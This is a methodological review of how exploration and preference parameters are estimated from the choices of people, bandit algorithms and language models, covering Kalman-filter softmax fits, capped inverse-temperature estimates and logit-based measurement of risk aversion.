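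Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, the agent favours arms because it knows little about them. In random exploration, its choices become noisier and depend less on the estimated values. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, found both in pooled data from 1,392 people. Each game in their task starts with four instructed pulls, after which the player has either one free choice or six. The player can use what the first free choice reveals only in the long games. On that choice, people picked the less familiar arm more often in the long games than in the short ones, and their fitted decision noise was also higher.

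*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated both kinds of exploration in people, language models and three standard bandit algorithms. The algorithms make the study unusually informative because their rules are public, so we can check the fitted parameters against them. The language models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, are all well behind the current frontier.

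### Two tasks and one model

In the two-armed task, each arm's average payout is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and stays fixed for a game of ten rounds. Individual payouts vary around that average with a variance of 10. Forty-five people played 20 games each, and each language model played 300 games. The four-armed task is a single game of 300 rounds. The arms' average payouts start at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and every round each average moves 1.64% of the way toward 50 and also changes by a random amount. Thirty-one people played this game once, and each language model played it 15 times. The language models were told that they were a real human player, then received their past choices and rewards as text.

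The decision model assumes that the agent learns with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate Q of each arm's average and a standard deviation S that measures the uncertainty of the estimate. After a reward r from an arm,

new Q = Q + κ(r − Q) and new S² = (1 − κ)S², where κ = S²/(S² + σ²)

and σ² is the variance of single payouts. In the two-armed task, Q starts at 0 and S at 10. The first pull of an arm therefore has κ = 100/110 = 0.91, so a reward of 11 raises Q to 10, and S falls to 3.0. A second pull reduces S to 2.2, while an arm that nobody has pulled keeps its S of 10. In the drifting task, the filter also moves every estimate toward 50 between rounds and increases its uncertainty, so uncertainty about a neglected arm grows back. Zhang and colleagues gave the filter the true rate of drift, which the instructions did not reveal to the players.

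A softmax choice rule turns these quantities into choices:

P(arm k) is proportional to exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρ·(1 if k was the last choice, otherwise 0)])

The parameter φ is an uncertainty bonus that represents directed exploration, ρ is a repetition bonus, and a low β represents random exploration. In the two-armed task, people's φ was 1.08, which means they valued an untried arm 7.5 points more than an arm with the same estimated reward that they had pulled once.

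The log-odds of choosing arm A over arm B are

β(Q_A − Q_B) + βφ(S_A − S_B) + βρ(R_A − R_B)

where R is 1 for the last choice and 0 otherwise. This is a linear equation with three unknown coefficients, β, βφ and βρ. Zhang and colleagues stack the differences from every round into a matrix with three columns, and show that the coefficients are identifiable if the matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others.

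The second round of the two-armed game shows how this can fail. The arm just pulled always has an S of 3.0 and the other an S of 10, so the difference in uncertainty is always −7 times the difference in repetition. An agent that switches may be seeking uncertainty or avoiding repetition, and we cannot determine which from second rounds alone. Later rounds let us separate the two explanations. For example, if the agent has pulled each arm once, the arms are equally uncertain but only one was the last choice.

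When the rank condition holds, the data identify the product βφ, and the researcher must divide by β to get φ. If β is zero, the model predicts the same random choices for every value of φ, so φ cannot be identified. If β is close to zero, φ is identifiable in principle, but dividing by β turns a small error in the product into a large error in φ.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a successful parameter recovery test with 100 simulated players of the four-armed game, using parameters drawn from the distribution they had estimated for people. The recovered group averages were 0.171 for β, 0.872 for φ and 5.41 for ρ, against true values of 0.168, 0.879 and 5.45. This is good evidence that the model is practically identifiable for an agent that resembles a person, but little evidence that it is for the language models, whose estimates of φ in the same task run from −2.5 to −10.5, each from 15 games.

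### People and language models

The table gives the estimated group averages. Arrows run from the condition with little or no thinking to the one with more. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, either asking for only a number or inviting the model to write out its reasoning first. They changed the built-in thinking setting for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks.

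| Agent | β, two arms | φ, two arms | β, four arms | φ, four arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.04 | −7.98 → −10.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 0.07 → 0.10 | −6.56 → −4.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 0.08 → 0.10 | −6.06 → −2.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 0.10 → 0.11 | −4.19 → −2.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 0.14 → 0.09 | −4.42 → −3.46 |
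| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.14 | −2.46 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

In the two-armed task, thinking raised both β and φ in all five comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking makes the models explore less randomly and more deliberately, and so more like people. The result for φ does not depend on the softmax rule, because the uncertainty coefficient also rose in all five comparisons when they fitted a probit regression, in which no other parameter multiplies it. Adding the uncertainty bonus to the behavioural model also raised the average probability it assigned to DeepSeek-R1's held-out choices from about 70% to 77%, while for DeepSeek-V3 without thinking the average stayed at about 73%.

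More directed exploration did not reliably earn more points in such a short game. Regret, the number of points lost compared with always pulling the best arm, fell with thinking in only two of the five comparisons. DeepSeek-V3's regret rose from 10.9 to 16.6 with thinking, compared with 11.3 for people.

In the four-armed task, φ was negative for every language model, which Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a failure to engage in effective directed exploration. Thinking raised φ in four of the five comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, but its β also halved, so part of the apparent fall in φ comes from dividing by a smaller number. The product of average β and average φ rose in all five comparisons, including from −0.75 to −0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. Regret fell in all five, including from 3,599 to 2,473 for GPT-4o-mini and from 3,686 to 1,504 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the eleven language-model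 conditions, a higher product almost always went with lower regret (a rank correlation of 0.91). The product therefore tracks something about how well these models play, but regret is not an independent test because it comes from the same choices as the fit.

The comparison with people is weaker. People had a regret of 1,509, about the same as the best language models, although φ is positive for people and negative for the models. So a model with a negative φ can evidently play about as well as a person.

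Whether the language models explore more randomly than people depends on which terms the behavioural model includes. With φ and ρ included, all eleven conditions have a lower β than people. With neither term, nine of the eleven have a higher β than people. An arm that an agent has chosen many times tends to have both a high estimated value and a low uncertainty, so a strongly negative φ can account for choices that the simpler model attributes to value. Leaving out ρ alone lowers people's φ from 0.88 to 0.16. The arm someone has just pulled is usually the one they know best, so without a repetition bonus the model can only explain repeated choices as a weaker preference for uncertainty. All these fits satisfy the rank condition, which requires only that the columns not be perfectly collinear.

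With high thinking, o3-mini's φ of 2.56, more than twice the human value, suggested that it does plenty of directed exploration. Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with another model, which has a single parameter for how fast exploratory noise shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls. On that measure, o3-mini commits too early to whichever arm is ahead, and they describe it as failing to do the directed exploration it needs.

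*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* avoids some of these difficulties by measuring information gathering directly. Players sample four buttons, one of which is biased toward red, and then name the biased one. Sampling earns no points, so players don't give up any by exploring. Sampling loss is how much a perfect reasoner's success rate would fall if it had the player's samples instead of the best possible ones. Inference loss is how far the player's success rate falls below that of a perfect reasoner with the same samples. Extended reasoning cut the language models' inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points but their sampling loss by only 3.0, and every language model sampled worse than people did. The best strategy in this task is to sample the button most likely to be biased, not the least familiar one, so the result concerns the quality of exploration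 and can't be used to estimate φ. It still supports the conclusion that extended reasoning improves how language models use information more than how they choose what to gather.

### Algorithms whose rules are known

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that language models run a Kalman filter. They call the model a "projection framework", which places an agent's choices at the nearest point on a few interpretable axes. These are closest-fit parameters under misspecification, and the claim is that they still track real properties of the agent. To test it, they fitted three algorithms that lie outside the model:

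- ε-greedy pulls a random arm with probability ε, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average, which shrinks as the arm accumulates pulls, and takes the highest total.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from its current beliefs and takes the highest draw.

UCB, the only agent with an explicit uncertainty bonus, had a φ of 1.40 in the ten-round, two-armed task, compared with −1.84 for Thompson sampling and −5.63 for ε-greedy with ε at 0.1. The probit regression ranked them in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues increased ε in steps, β fell at every step. These results are the strongest evidence for the projection reading, because φ is highest for the agent with a bonus and β falls as an agent becomes more random, even though the fitted model is wrong for all three agents.

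The full results for ε-greedy are less reassuring. They come from two-armed games of 300 rounds:

| ε | β | φ | βφ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.25 | 2.29 | 12.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.53 | −0.50 | 9.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.082 | −4.01 | −0.33 | 5.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.72 | −0.04 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.037 | 4.57 | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.07 | 0.32 | 1.49 |

The algorithm has no uncertainty bonus at any setting. Its fitted φ of 27 at ε = 0.9 is large mostly because it comes from dividing by a β of 0.012. It does not show that an agent which picks at random nine times out of ten favours unfamiliar arms far more than any other agent in the study. The product βφ, which affects the predicted choices, goes only from −0.50 to 0.32 as ε rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A researcher who reports φ for a noisy agent should also report βφ.

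The product isn't zero either, though, and it changes sign. The negative values at low ε probably arise because ε-greedy's choice doesn't depend on the size of the lead. At ε = 0.1 it takes the leading arm 95% of the time, whether the lead is 2 points or 20. With β = 0.111, a softmax on value alone gives an arm that leads by 2 points a probability of only 56%. The leading arm is usually the one just pulled and the one with the lowest uncertainty, so the fit can make up part of the shortfall with a positive ρ, which favours repeating the last choice, and a negative φ, which favours less uncertain arms. It can do this even though ε-greedy uses neither the last choice nor uncertainty to select an arm.

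The positive values may come from the way each game starts rather than from curiosity. The implementation pulls every arm once before it applies the rule, so the second pull always goes to the untried arm, which has an S of 10, while the other arm has an S of 3.0. At ε = 0.9, the later pulls are close to even and leave both arms about equally familiar, so the opening could dominate the estimate. The fitted bonus gives the forced second pull a probability of about 90%. At ε = 0, the bonus for the untried arm is 3.25 × 7 = 22.8 points, enough to outweigh the repetition bonus of 12.5 on that pull. This explanation assumes that the fits include the opening pulls.

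Testing the model on held-out choices would not have exposed the problem. In the ten-round task, adding the uncertainty bonus to the model raised the average probability it assigned to ε-greedy's held-out choices from about 78% to 80%. For UCB, the only one of the three algorithms that uses a bonus, the average stayed at 89%. Better prediction therefore doesn't show that an agent uses the process a parameter is named after.

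In the four-armed task, UCB's φ was −9.98, lower than that of any language model except GPT-4o-mini with thinking. UCB's bonus for an arm depends on how often it has pulled the arm and hardly at all on how long ago. If UCB doesn't pull an arm from round 100 to round 200, the arm's bonus grows by only about 6%. Over the same period, a standard Kalman filter with the study's drift settings raises its uncertainty about a previously well-sampled arm from about 2.2 points to 9.1. UCB therefore keeps pulling the same arm while the filter's uncertainty about the others climbs, and the fit gives it a negative φ, as if it were avoiding uncertain arms. The ε-greedy estimates for this task can't be used for comparison because the study reports two conflicting sets.

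Zhang and colleagues could fairly defend the estimate as a description of behaviour. UCB assumes that payouts are fixed, so in a drifting environment it fails to recheck arms whose values have become uncertain. Its regret was 2,308, well above the human figure. But on this reading, φ measures whether an agent's choices favour the arms to which a well-informed Kalman filter would assign high uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the agent's own rule rewards uncertainty. A language model with a φ of −4 in the same task might have no uncertainty bonus, or it might have one and wrongly treat the payouts as fixed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the language models over-commit early because they assume fixed rewards.

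The tables support comparisons within one task, either between agents with a similar β or on the scale of βφ. One such comparison shows that directed exploration rises with thinking in the two-armed task, and the probit regression independently supports this. Zero can't be taken as the point where directed exploration begins, because an algorithm with no bonus can have a βφ well above or below zero.

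### What a low β can mean

UCB also undermines the usual reading of β as a measure of random exploration. After the opening pulls, UCB always chooses the arm with the highest total, so its choices involve no randomness. Yet its β in the four-armed task was 0.057, a third of the human value and lower than in ten of the eleven language-model conditions. In a separate exercise with the two-armed task, Zhang and colleagues increased the constant that multiplies UCB's bonus, and β fell steadily. They count this among the consistent trends, but the constant controls directed rather than random exploration. UCB's bonus has a different form from φS, so a larger bonus produces more choices that the fitted model can only account for as noise.

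Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, had shown the same effect with simulated learners. In their tasks the payouts sometimes change abruptly, and some of the learners respond by temporarily raising their learning rate. When Nassar and Gold fitted a model with a fixed learning rate to these learners, the estimated learning rate was too high, because the bursts of fast learning influenced the fit more than the long quiet periods. The estimated β was too low, so the adaptive learners looked like heavy explorers. Fitting a fully adaptive model to learners with a fixed rate also made the estimated β too low.

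The standard checks did not reveal the error. The wrong model beat random choice on the Bayesian information criterion, and its confidence intervals looked like those of a correct fit. A learner with a fixed rate and much exploration could even score about the same as one with an adaptive rate and little exploration, although the estimates were misleading only for the second. Looking only at the choices just after a change in payouts revealed the error in a task where learners stated their predictions as numbers, but not in a four-armed task where they only made choices. Nassar and Gold recommend tasks that make people report the quantity of interest directly. Researchers can easily ask a language model for its estimate of each arm, though the answer may not be what drives its choices.

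Lowering the sampling temperature should raise β, but Zhang and colleagues found no systematic change in any parameter when they ran the basic language models at low, default and high temperatures. The same ambiguity may explain this. They take the result as evidence that the effects of thinking are not a by-product of random text generation. It also suggests that β was not mainly measuring that randomness. If a language model gives nearly all its probability to one arm after any given history, changing the temperature hardly alters its choices, and a low β must come from a mismatch between its rule and the fitted one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched arms after only 3% of losses at strict settings. Agents that consistent can also drive β to the upper limit of a fit.

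People's decision rules can't be read directly, so Luo and colleagues tested indirectly whether fitted noise is really structure that a simple model misses. If so, a flexible enough model should find it. They trained several kinds of neural network on the same choices to see whether the extra noise in the long games would shrink. The networks fitted better than the standard model, with a pseudo-R² of up to 0.39 against 0.22, so some of what the standard model treats as noise is predictable. But choices in the long games were still harder to predict than those in the short games. The standard model fitted to each person predicted 79.9% of choices in the short games and 73.7% in the long ones, while networks given each person's identity predicted 81.9% and 75.9%. The gap was already present in people's first game, and it remained when the networks could use data from earlier games.

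These results make it likely that people choose more randomly when exploration is worth more, though they can't rule out causes that leave no trace in the record, such as a passing thought. They concern the difference between two conditions in the same task. The absolute level of β is harder to interpret because the network results showed that part of it reflects the simplicity of the standard model.

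### The same agent in a different task

UCB had a φ of 1.40 in one task and −9.98 in the other, although only a starting value for the spread of rewards changed in its code. Lengthening a task can also change an estimate. For ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, ρ was 0.93 in two-armed games of ten rounds and 9.53 in games of 300, even though the algorithm stores nothing about its last choice beyond the averages. A difference in φ or ρ between two studies is therefore not evidence that their agents differ.

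Human learning parameters have a similar problem, which Eckstein and colleagues traced partly to differences in what each task requires. In one of their tasks, the correct box paid out only 75% of the time, so an empty box was weak evidence of a wrong choice. In another, feedback was always accurate. People who learned quickly from bad outcomes did worse in the first task and better in the second. With age, the learning rate for bad outcomes fell to a minimum at about 13 to 15 in the first task but rose into early adulthood in the second, so the age trend in one task could not be generalised to the other.

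Poor estimation could produce such results, because the effects of the learning rate and β are hard to separate. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, describe a standard learning model in which a reward raises an arm's scaled value by the learning rate times β, and the value then decays at the learning rate. A first reward therefore adds 0.5 whether the learning rate is 0.1 and β is 5, or the learning rate is 0.2 and β is 2.5. The two cases differ only in how fast that 0.5 decays. After five unrewarded rounds, it has fallen to 0.30 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the fitting problem is not convex, so a search for the best parameters can stop at a local optimum.

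Eckstein and colleagues checked for this by simulating people who kept the same parameters in all three tasks, and fitting their choices in the same way as the real participants' choices. In the simulated data, each parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks, so the method could have detected stable traits. In the real data, a learning rate in one task predicted its counterpart in another only weakly, if at all, and people with a higher learning rate for bad outcomes in one task tended, if anything, to have a lower one in another. However, people with more decision noise did worse in all three tasks.

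## Agents that choose with almost no randomness

An estimate of β depends on how often an agent departs from the option its values favour. In the bandit fits, an algorithm that never chooses at random got a low β because its rule differed from the fitted one. When an agent almost always takes the option the fitted rule favours, the estimate can instead be too high, because nothing in the data stops it from rising.

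Suppose an agent chooses 100 times between two options whose values differ by one unit, and takes the better one every time. Softmax gives each of these choices a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so

log-likelihood = −100·log(1 + e^(−β))

The log-likelihood is −0.67 at β = 5 and −0.005 at β = 10. It keeps rising toward 0 as β increases, so β has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The usual 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best possible. Here that means every β above about 3.9, so the choices give only a lower bound. More data raise this bound slowly, to about 6.3 with 1,000 correct choices out of 1,000.

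The prior or the search limit then determines the reported estimate. With a flat prior between 0 and 5, the posterior mean for the 100 choices is about 4.4. It rises to 12.5 with an upper limit of 20 and to 17.6 with a limit of 30. All three limits are in use. hBayesDM, a software package for fitting decision models, includes a two-armed bandit model with a limit of 5. The model's code appears in the forum thread *Repeated measure hierarchical reinforcement learning with groups*. ALPN Lab's *Implementing the Rescorla-Wagner model in Stan* teaches a similar learning model with a limit of 20, and hBayesDM's models of risk aversion have a limit of 30.

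### Estimates at the limit

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026), Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a learning model to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, all now well behind the frontier. Each language model chose 100 times between two planets, X and Y, to find gold, and saw its earlier choices and rewards each time. It had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. In the symmetric task both planets paid out with probability 0.25. In the asymmetric task one paid out with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. Every language model did each task 200 times at each of four settings:

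| Setting | Sampling temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Default-like | 1 | 1 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 1 |

Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) whose probabilities add up to at least p. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has at least half the probability, so a top-p of 0.5 always selects it. The strict and moderate settings therefore remove all randomness from sampling, and any switching between answers under these settings must come from a change in which answer is more likely.

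In the symmetric task, the language models nearly always began with X and then stuck to one planet. At the strict setting, each language model made 80% or more of its choices for a single planet in at least 90% of its runs. People in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly.

The fitted model starts both planets' values at 0, moves the chosen planet's value a fixed fraction (the learning rate) of the way toward each outcome, and uses softmax to turn the values into choice probabilities. The fit is hierarchical and treats each run as a separate agent. Wang and colleagues restricted the softmax parameter β to between 0 and 5, using the same limits and priors as the hBayesDM code. In the symmetric task, every group estimate of β was between 4.998 and 4.999, while the group learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost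 deterministically, and they deny that the limit on β distorted the result. Later they acknowledge that a richer model might show that β reached its upper limit because the fitted model was misspecified.

The estimates are at the limit because higher values would fit the data better. The prior for the group β is flat between 0 and 5, so only 0.04% of it lies above 4.998. In the example with 100 choices, the likelihood was nearly flat by β = 5, and the posterior mean was 4.4. A posterior concentrated this close to the limit means that the likelihood was still rising steeply there.

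A β of 5 is not high on this scale if the fit coded rewards as 0 and 1, as the reported totals suggest. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and one that the agent has never visited stays at 0. The log-odds of staying are then 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, so the agent should leave 22% of the time. With the same value difference, β would have to be about 14 to match the 3% rate of DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 at the strict setting.

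The estimate of β also fails to distinguish agents that behave differently. At the exploratory setting, DeepSeek switched after about 15% of losses after the opening trials, yet its estimated β was above 4.998. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 should halve β, but a fall from 14 to 7 would not show in the estimate because both values are above the limit.

In the asymmetric task, most estimates again lay between 4.991 and 4.998. The one clear exception was Gemini-2.5 at the exploratory setting, with a β of 0.93. It switched after 51% of losses and 32% of wins, which was inconsistent enough to put the estimate well inside the allowed range. But about 2% of its answers were invalid, and the study counted these as unrewarded choices, so part of the apparent randomness came from badly formatted answers.

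One commenter in the forum thread sees no reason for an upper limit on β, and another points out that β must be judged against the scale of the rewards. The researcher who started the thread had used the code to fit data from people in a similar task, and got estimates of around 2 after raising the limit to 10. A limit of 5 is high enough for estimates like these, but too low for an agent that almost never switches.

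### A reliable learning rate that may not be valid

Wang and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in estimates that reflects stable differences. In the symmetric task, it was close to zero for β and high for the learning rate. As the study explains, the result for β is a consequence of the limit, because when every run has a β of almost exactly 5, there are no differences to measure reliably.

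High reliability doesn't show that the learning rate is correct, because a distortion that affects every run in the same way is also repeatable. It is also unclear what trait the differences between runs could represent, since all runs of a language model use the same agent. At the strict setting, those differences must come largely from the rewards each run happened to receive.

The estimated learning rate may be unreliable. Both planets have a value of 0 until the first reward, because a loss leaves the chosen planet's value at 0. Until then, the model predicts an even split between them whatever the learning rate and β, but the language models tended to choose the same planet again. A term for repeating the last choice would account for this, but the fitted model has none.

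When β is capped and the model has no repetition term, a low learning rate is one of the few remaining ways to explain why an agent repeats a choice after losses. Suppose the chosen planet has a value of 0.25 and then pays nothing five times in a row. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value falls to 0.15, and at β = 5 the model predicts a 68% chance of staying. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 0.008 and the predicted chance of staying is 51%. The lower rate therefore fits a persistent agent better. If β could rise to 1,000, the model would predict staying more than 99.9% of the time at either learning rate, and this run of losses would hardly distinguish them.

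So the estimates of 0.09 to 0.22 may reflect slow learning, or they may be the capped model's closest fit to an agent with a strong habit of repeating its choices. Raising the cap and adding a repetition term would help to separate these explanations, as would simulating a fast learner with such a habit and fitting the capped model to its choices.

### Measuring preferences from logits

With some language models, researchers can calculate choice probabilities directly instead of waiting for rare mistakes. Before producing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then applies softmax to the logits divided by the sampling temperature T. When the answer is a single token, the difference between the logits of A and B, divided by T, is exactly the log-odds of choosing A over B. For an agent that would choose A 1,999 times out of 2,000 at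 T = 1, the difference is 7.6. A researcher with access to the logits can read this difference after asking the question once.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated risk aversion in this way. Each question offered two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and required a one-letter answer. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models in June 2026, without extended reasoning. Seven have public weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read their logits. For the other five, they estimated preferences from sampled choices, asking each estimation question 20 times.

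They first tested whether the answers met six conditions for treating them as the choices of an agent with a stable utility function:

- Completeness: the answer is always one of the labels offered.
- Reflexivity: two identical portfolios get equal probabilities.
- Monotonicity: a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
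- Continuity: as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the agent passes through indifference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others does not change the odds between those two.

Every language model had perfect scores for monotonicity and continuity. All scored at least 0.95 on transitivity except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.86. Completeness was also high, though Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels. Many models failed reflexivity and independence. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 on reflexivity, which means it gave one of two identical portfolios about 2,000 times the probability of the other.

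Buchanan and Foster then assumed a utility of V = μ − bR, where μ is the expected return in percent, R is the squared return plus the variance, and b measures risk aversion. In this model,

log-odds of A over B = β[(μ_A − μ_B) − b(R_A − R_B)]

The paper uses β for risk aversion and κ/T for the inverse temperature, which this report calls b and β. When logits are available, the paper regresses the log-odds on the differences in μ and R. In this report's notation, the slope on the μ difference is β, and b is minus the slope on the R difference divided by β. When only sampled choices are available, the paper fits the same equation by maximum likelihood. All runs used a sampling temperature of 1.

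| Language model | Data | β | b × 1,000 | Reflexivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.48 | 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.63 | 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.25 | 7.9 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.10 | 11.4 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
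| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.04 | 9.1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Choices | 1.04 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choices | 0.49 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Choices | 0.39 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Choices | 0.38 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Choices | 0.28 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

All twelve models are risk-averse on this measure, but they differ greatly in β. In a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, the fitted values imply that Gemma 4 takes the safer one about once in 2,000 choices and Llama 3.1 8B takes it 47% of the time. These figures ignore any effect of the order of the portfolios. Twenty sampled answers from Gemma 4 would almost certainly all be the same, so they would give only a lower bound on its log-odds, while its logits would give the log-odds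 themselves.

The independence scores also partly depend on β. Buchanan and Foster calculate the score as 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the absolute change in log-odds when the third portfolio is added. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a change of about 2.7, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 to a change of about 0.16. Dividing each change by that model's β gives about 1.8 units of utility for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from average scores, but they suggest that the third portfolio changes Llama's utilities more than Gemma's, even though Llama has the best independence score in the study.

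A wrong utility formula also affects the estimate of β differently in logits and sampled choices. In the regression on logits, a departure from the formula becomes a residual and need not change the slope, whereas in sampled choices, unexplained variation is treated as noise and lowers the estimate of β, as with the unmodelled preference for the first option in an earlier example. Claude 4.6 Sonnet has the lowest β among the five proprietary models and also the worst fit, with a pseudo-R² of 0.43. It always chose the same position when the two portfolios were identical. Its low β may therefore reflect a position effect that the formula captures poorly, and comparing it with a β estimated from logits could be misleading. The ratio b is less affected because this kind of noise tends to shrink both slopes together.

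Even when β is estimated from exact logits, it depends on the questions asked, so it is not a fixed property of the agent. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their chosen questions with a random set, β rose by 7% to 47% in all seven open-weight models, while b changed by at most 12%. For some models, rewording the question changed b more than β. Ministral's β changed little, but its b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both alternative wordings, which removes most of the difference between it and the other models. Llama 3.1 8B's b fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with one wording and to 0.0002, almost risk-neutral, with the other. Gemma 4's b stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

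Buchanan and Foster also checked the estimator against agents with known preferences. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the utility formula, with b set to 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On new questions the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors neither does, though the errors are tiny in practical terms. Because training pushed the logits toward the fitted formula, this resembles a parameter recovery test and doesn't show whether the formula is right for a model without this training.

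### Choosing questions for a consistent agent

When only sampled choices are available, it matters most which questions the agent is asked. If an agent chooses A with probability p, the information each answer gives about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent and 0.0005 when it takes one option 1,999 times out of 2,000. One answer in the first case therefore gives as much information as about 500 answers in the second.

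The best questions for estimating b and β differ slightly. Questions on which the agent is indifferent are good for estimating b, because a small change in b changes which option has the higher utility. They don't help to estimate β, because the agent is equally likely to choose either option whatever the value of β. The best questions for estimating β are those on which the agent takes the better option about 92% of the time.

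An agent's choices can reveal its risk aversion even if it never errs. Taking the riskier of two portfolios shows that b is below the ratio of the extra return to the extra R, and taking the safer one shows that b is above that ratio. In the example with returns of 5% and 12%, the ratio is 7/419, or 0.0167. Questions with ratios close to the agent's b can confine b to a narrow range while β stays unbounded. The same logic applies to other preference parameters, including loss aversion.

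Buchanan and Foster recommend two rounds of questions. The first should cover a wide range, to find roughly where the agent is indifferent. The second should concentrate on that region and repeat each question more often. In their own study, they asked every model the same widely spaced questions, each the same number of times. This suits a regression on logits and makes the models easier to compare, but it is inefficient for sampled choices.

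Questions near indifference also expose position effects. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the open-weight models chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to have equal utility. Position therefore decides the answer most often on the questions that are most useful for estimating preferences.

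They correct for this by taking half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders. If the log-odds of choosing the first label are 9 in one order and 5 in the other, the corrected preference is (9 − 5)/2 = 2. With 20 sampled answers in each order, the agent would probably choose the first label every time, so the preference could not be detected.

Some proprietary models provide enough information for this correction. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returns the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and that these consistently include the answer labels, although Buchanan and Foster treat the interface as giving no token probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses such probabilities as its choice data, at a temperature of 1 and with the two options in both orders. After checking that the two labels account for nearly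 all the probability returned, it divides each label's probability by their total. Without that check, the division could hide a problem like Llama 3.1 70B's. Researchers also need to add up the probabilities of each label's variants, such as the same word with and without a leading space, as *RBCorr* (2026) does.

### When token probabilities are not choice probabilities

For a single-token answer, β is inversely proportional to the sampling temperature, so a temperature of 0 makes β infinite whatever the agent's preferences, unless two options tie. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* proves the corresponding result for the softmax rule in general. If a fit to choices made at a temperature of 0 gives a finite β, the estimate must reflect the prior, a limit on β, or a mismatch between the fitted values and the agent's own.

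Researchers can also vary the sampling temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 halves log-odds of 7.6 to 3.8, so the rare answer appears about once in 46 choices instead of once in 2,000. Each answer then provides about ten times as much information about the original log-odds, which the researcher recovers by doubling the estimate. Too high a temperature produces invalid answers. Buchanan and Foster also point out that varying the temperature cannot replace varying the questions, because it only rescales the same log-odds.

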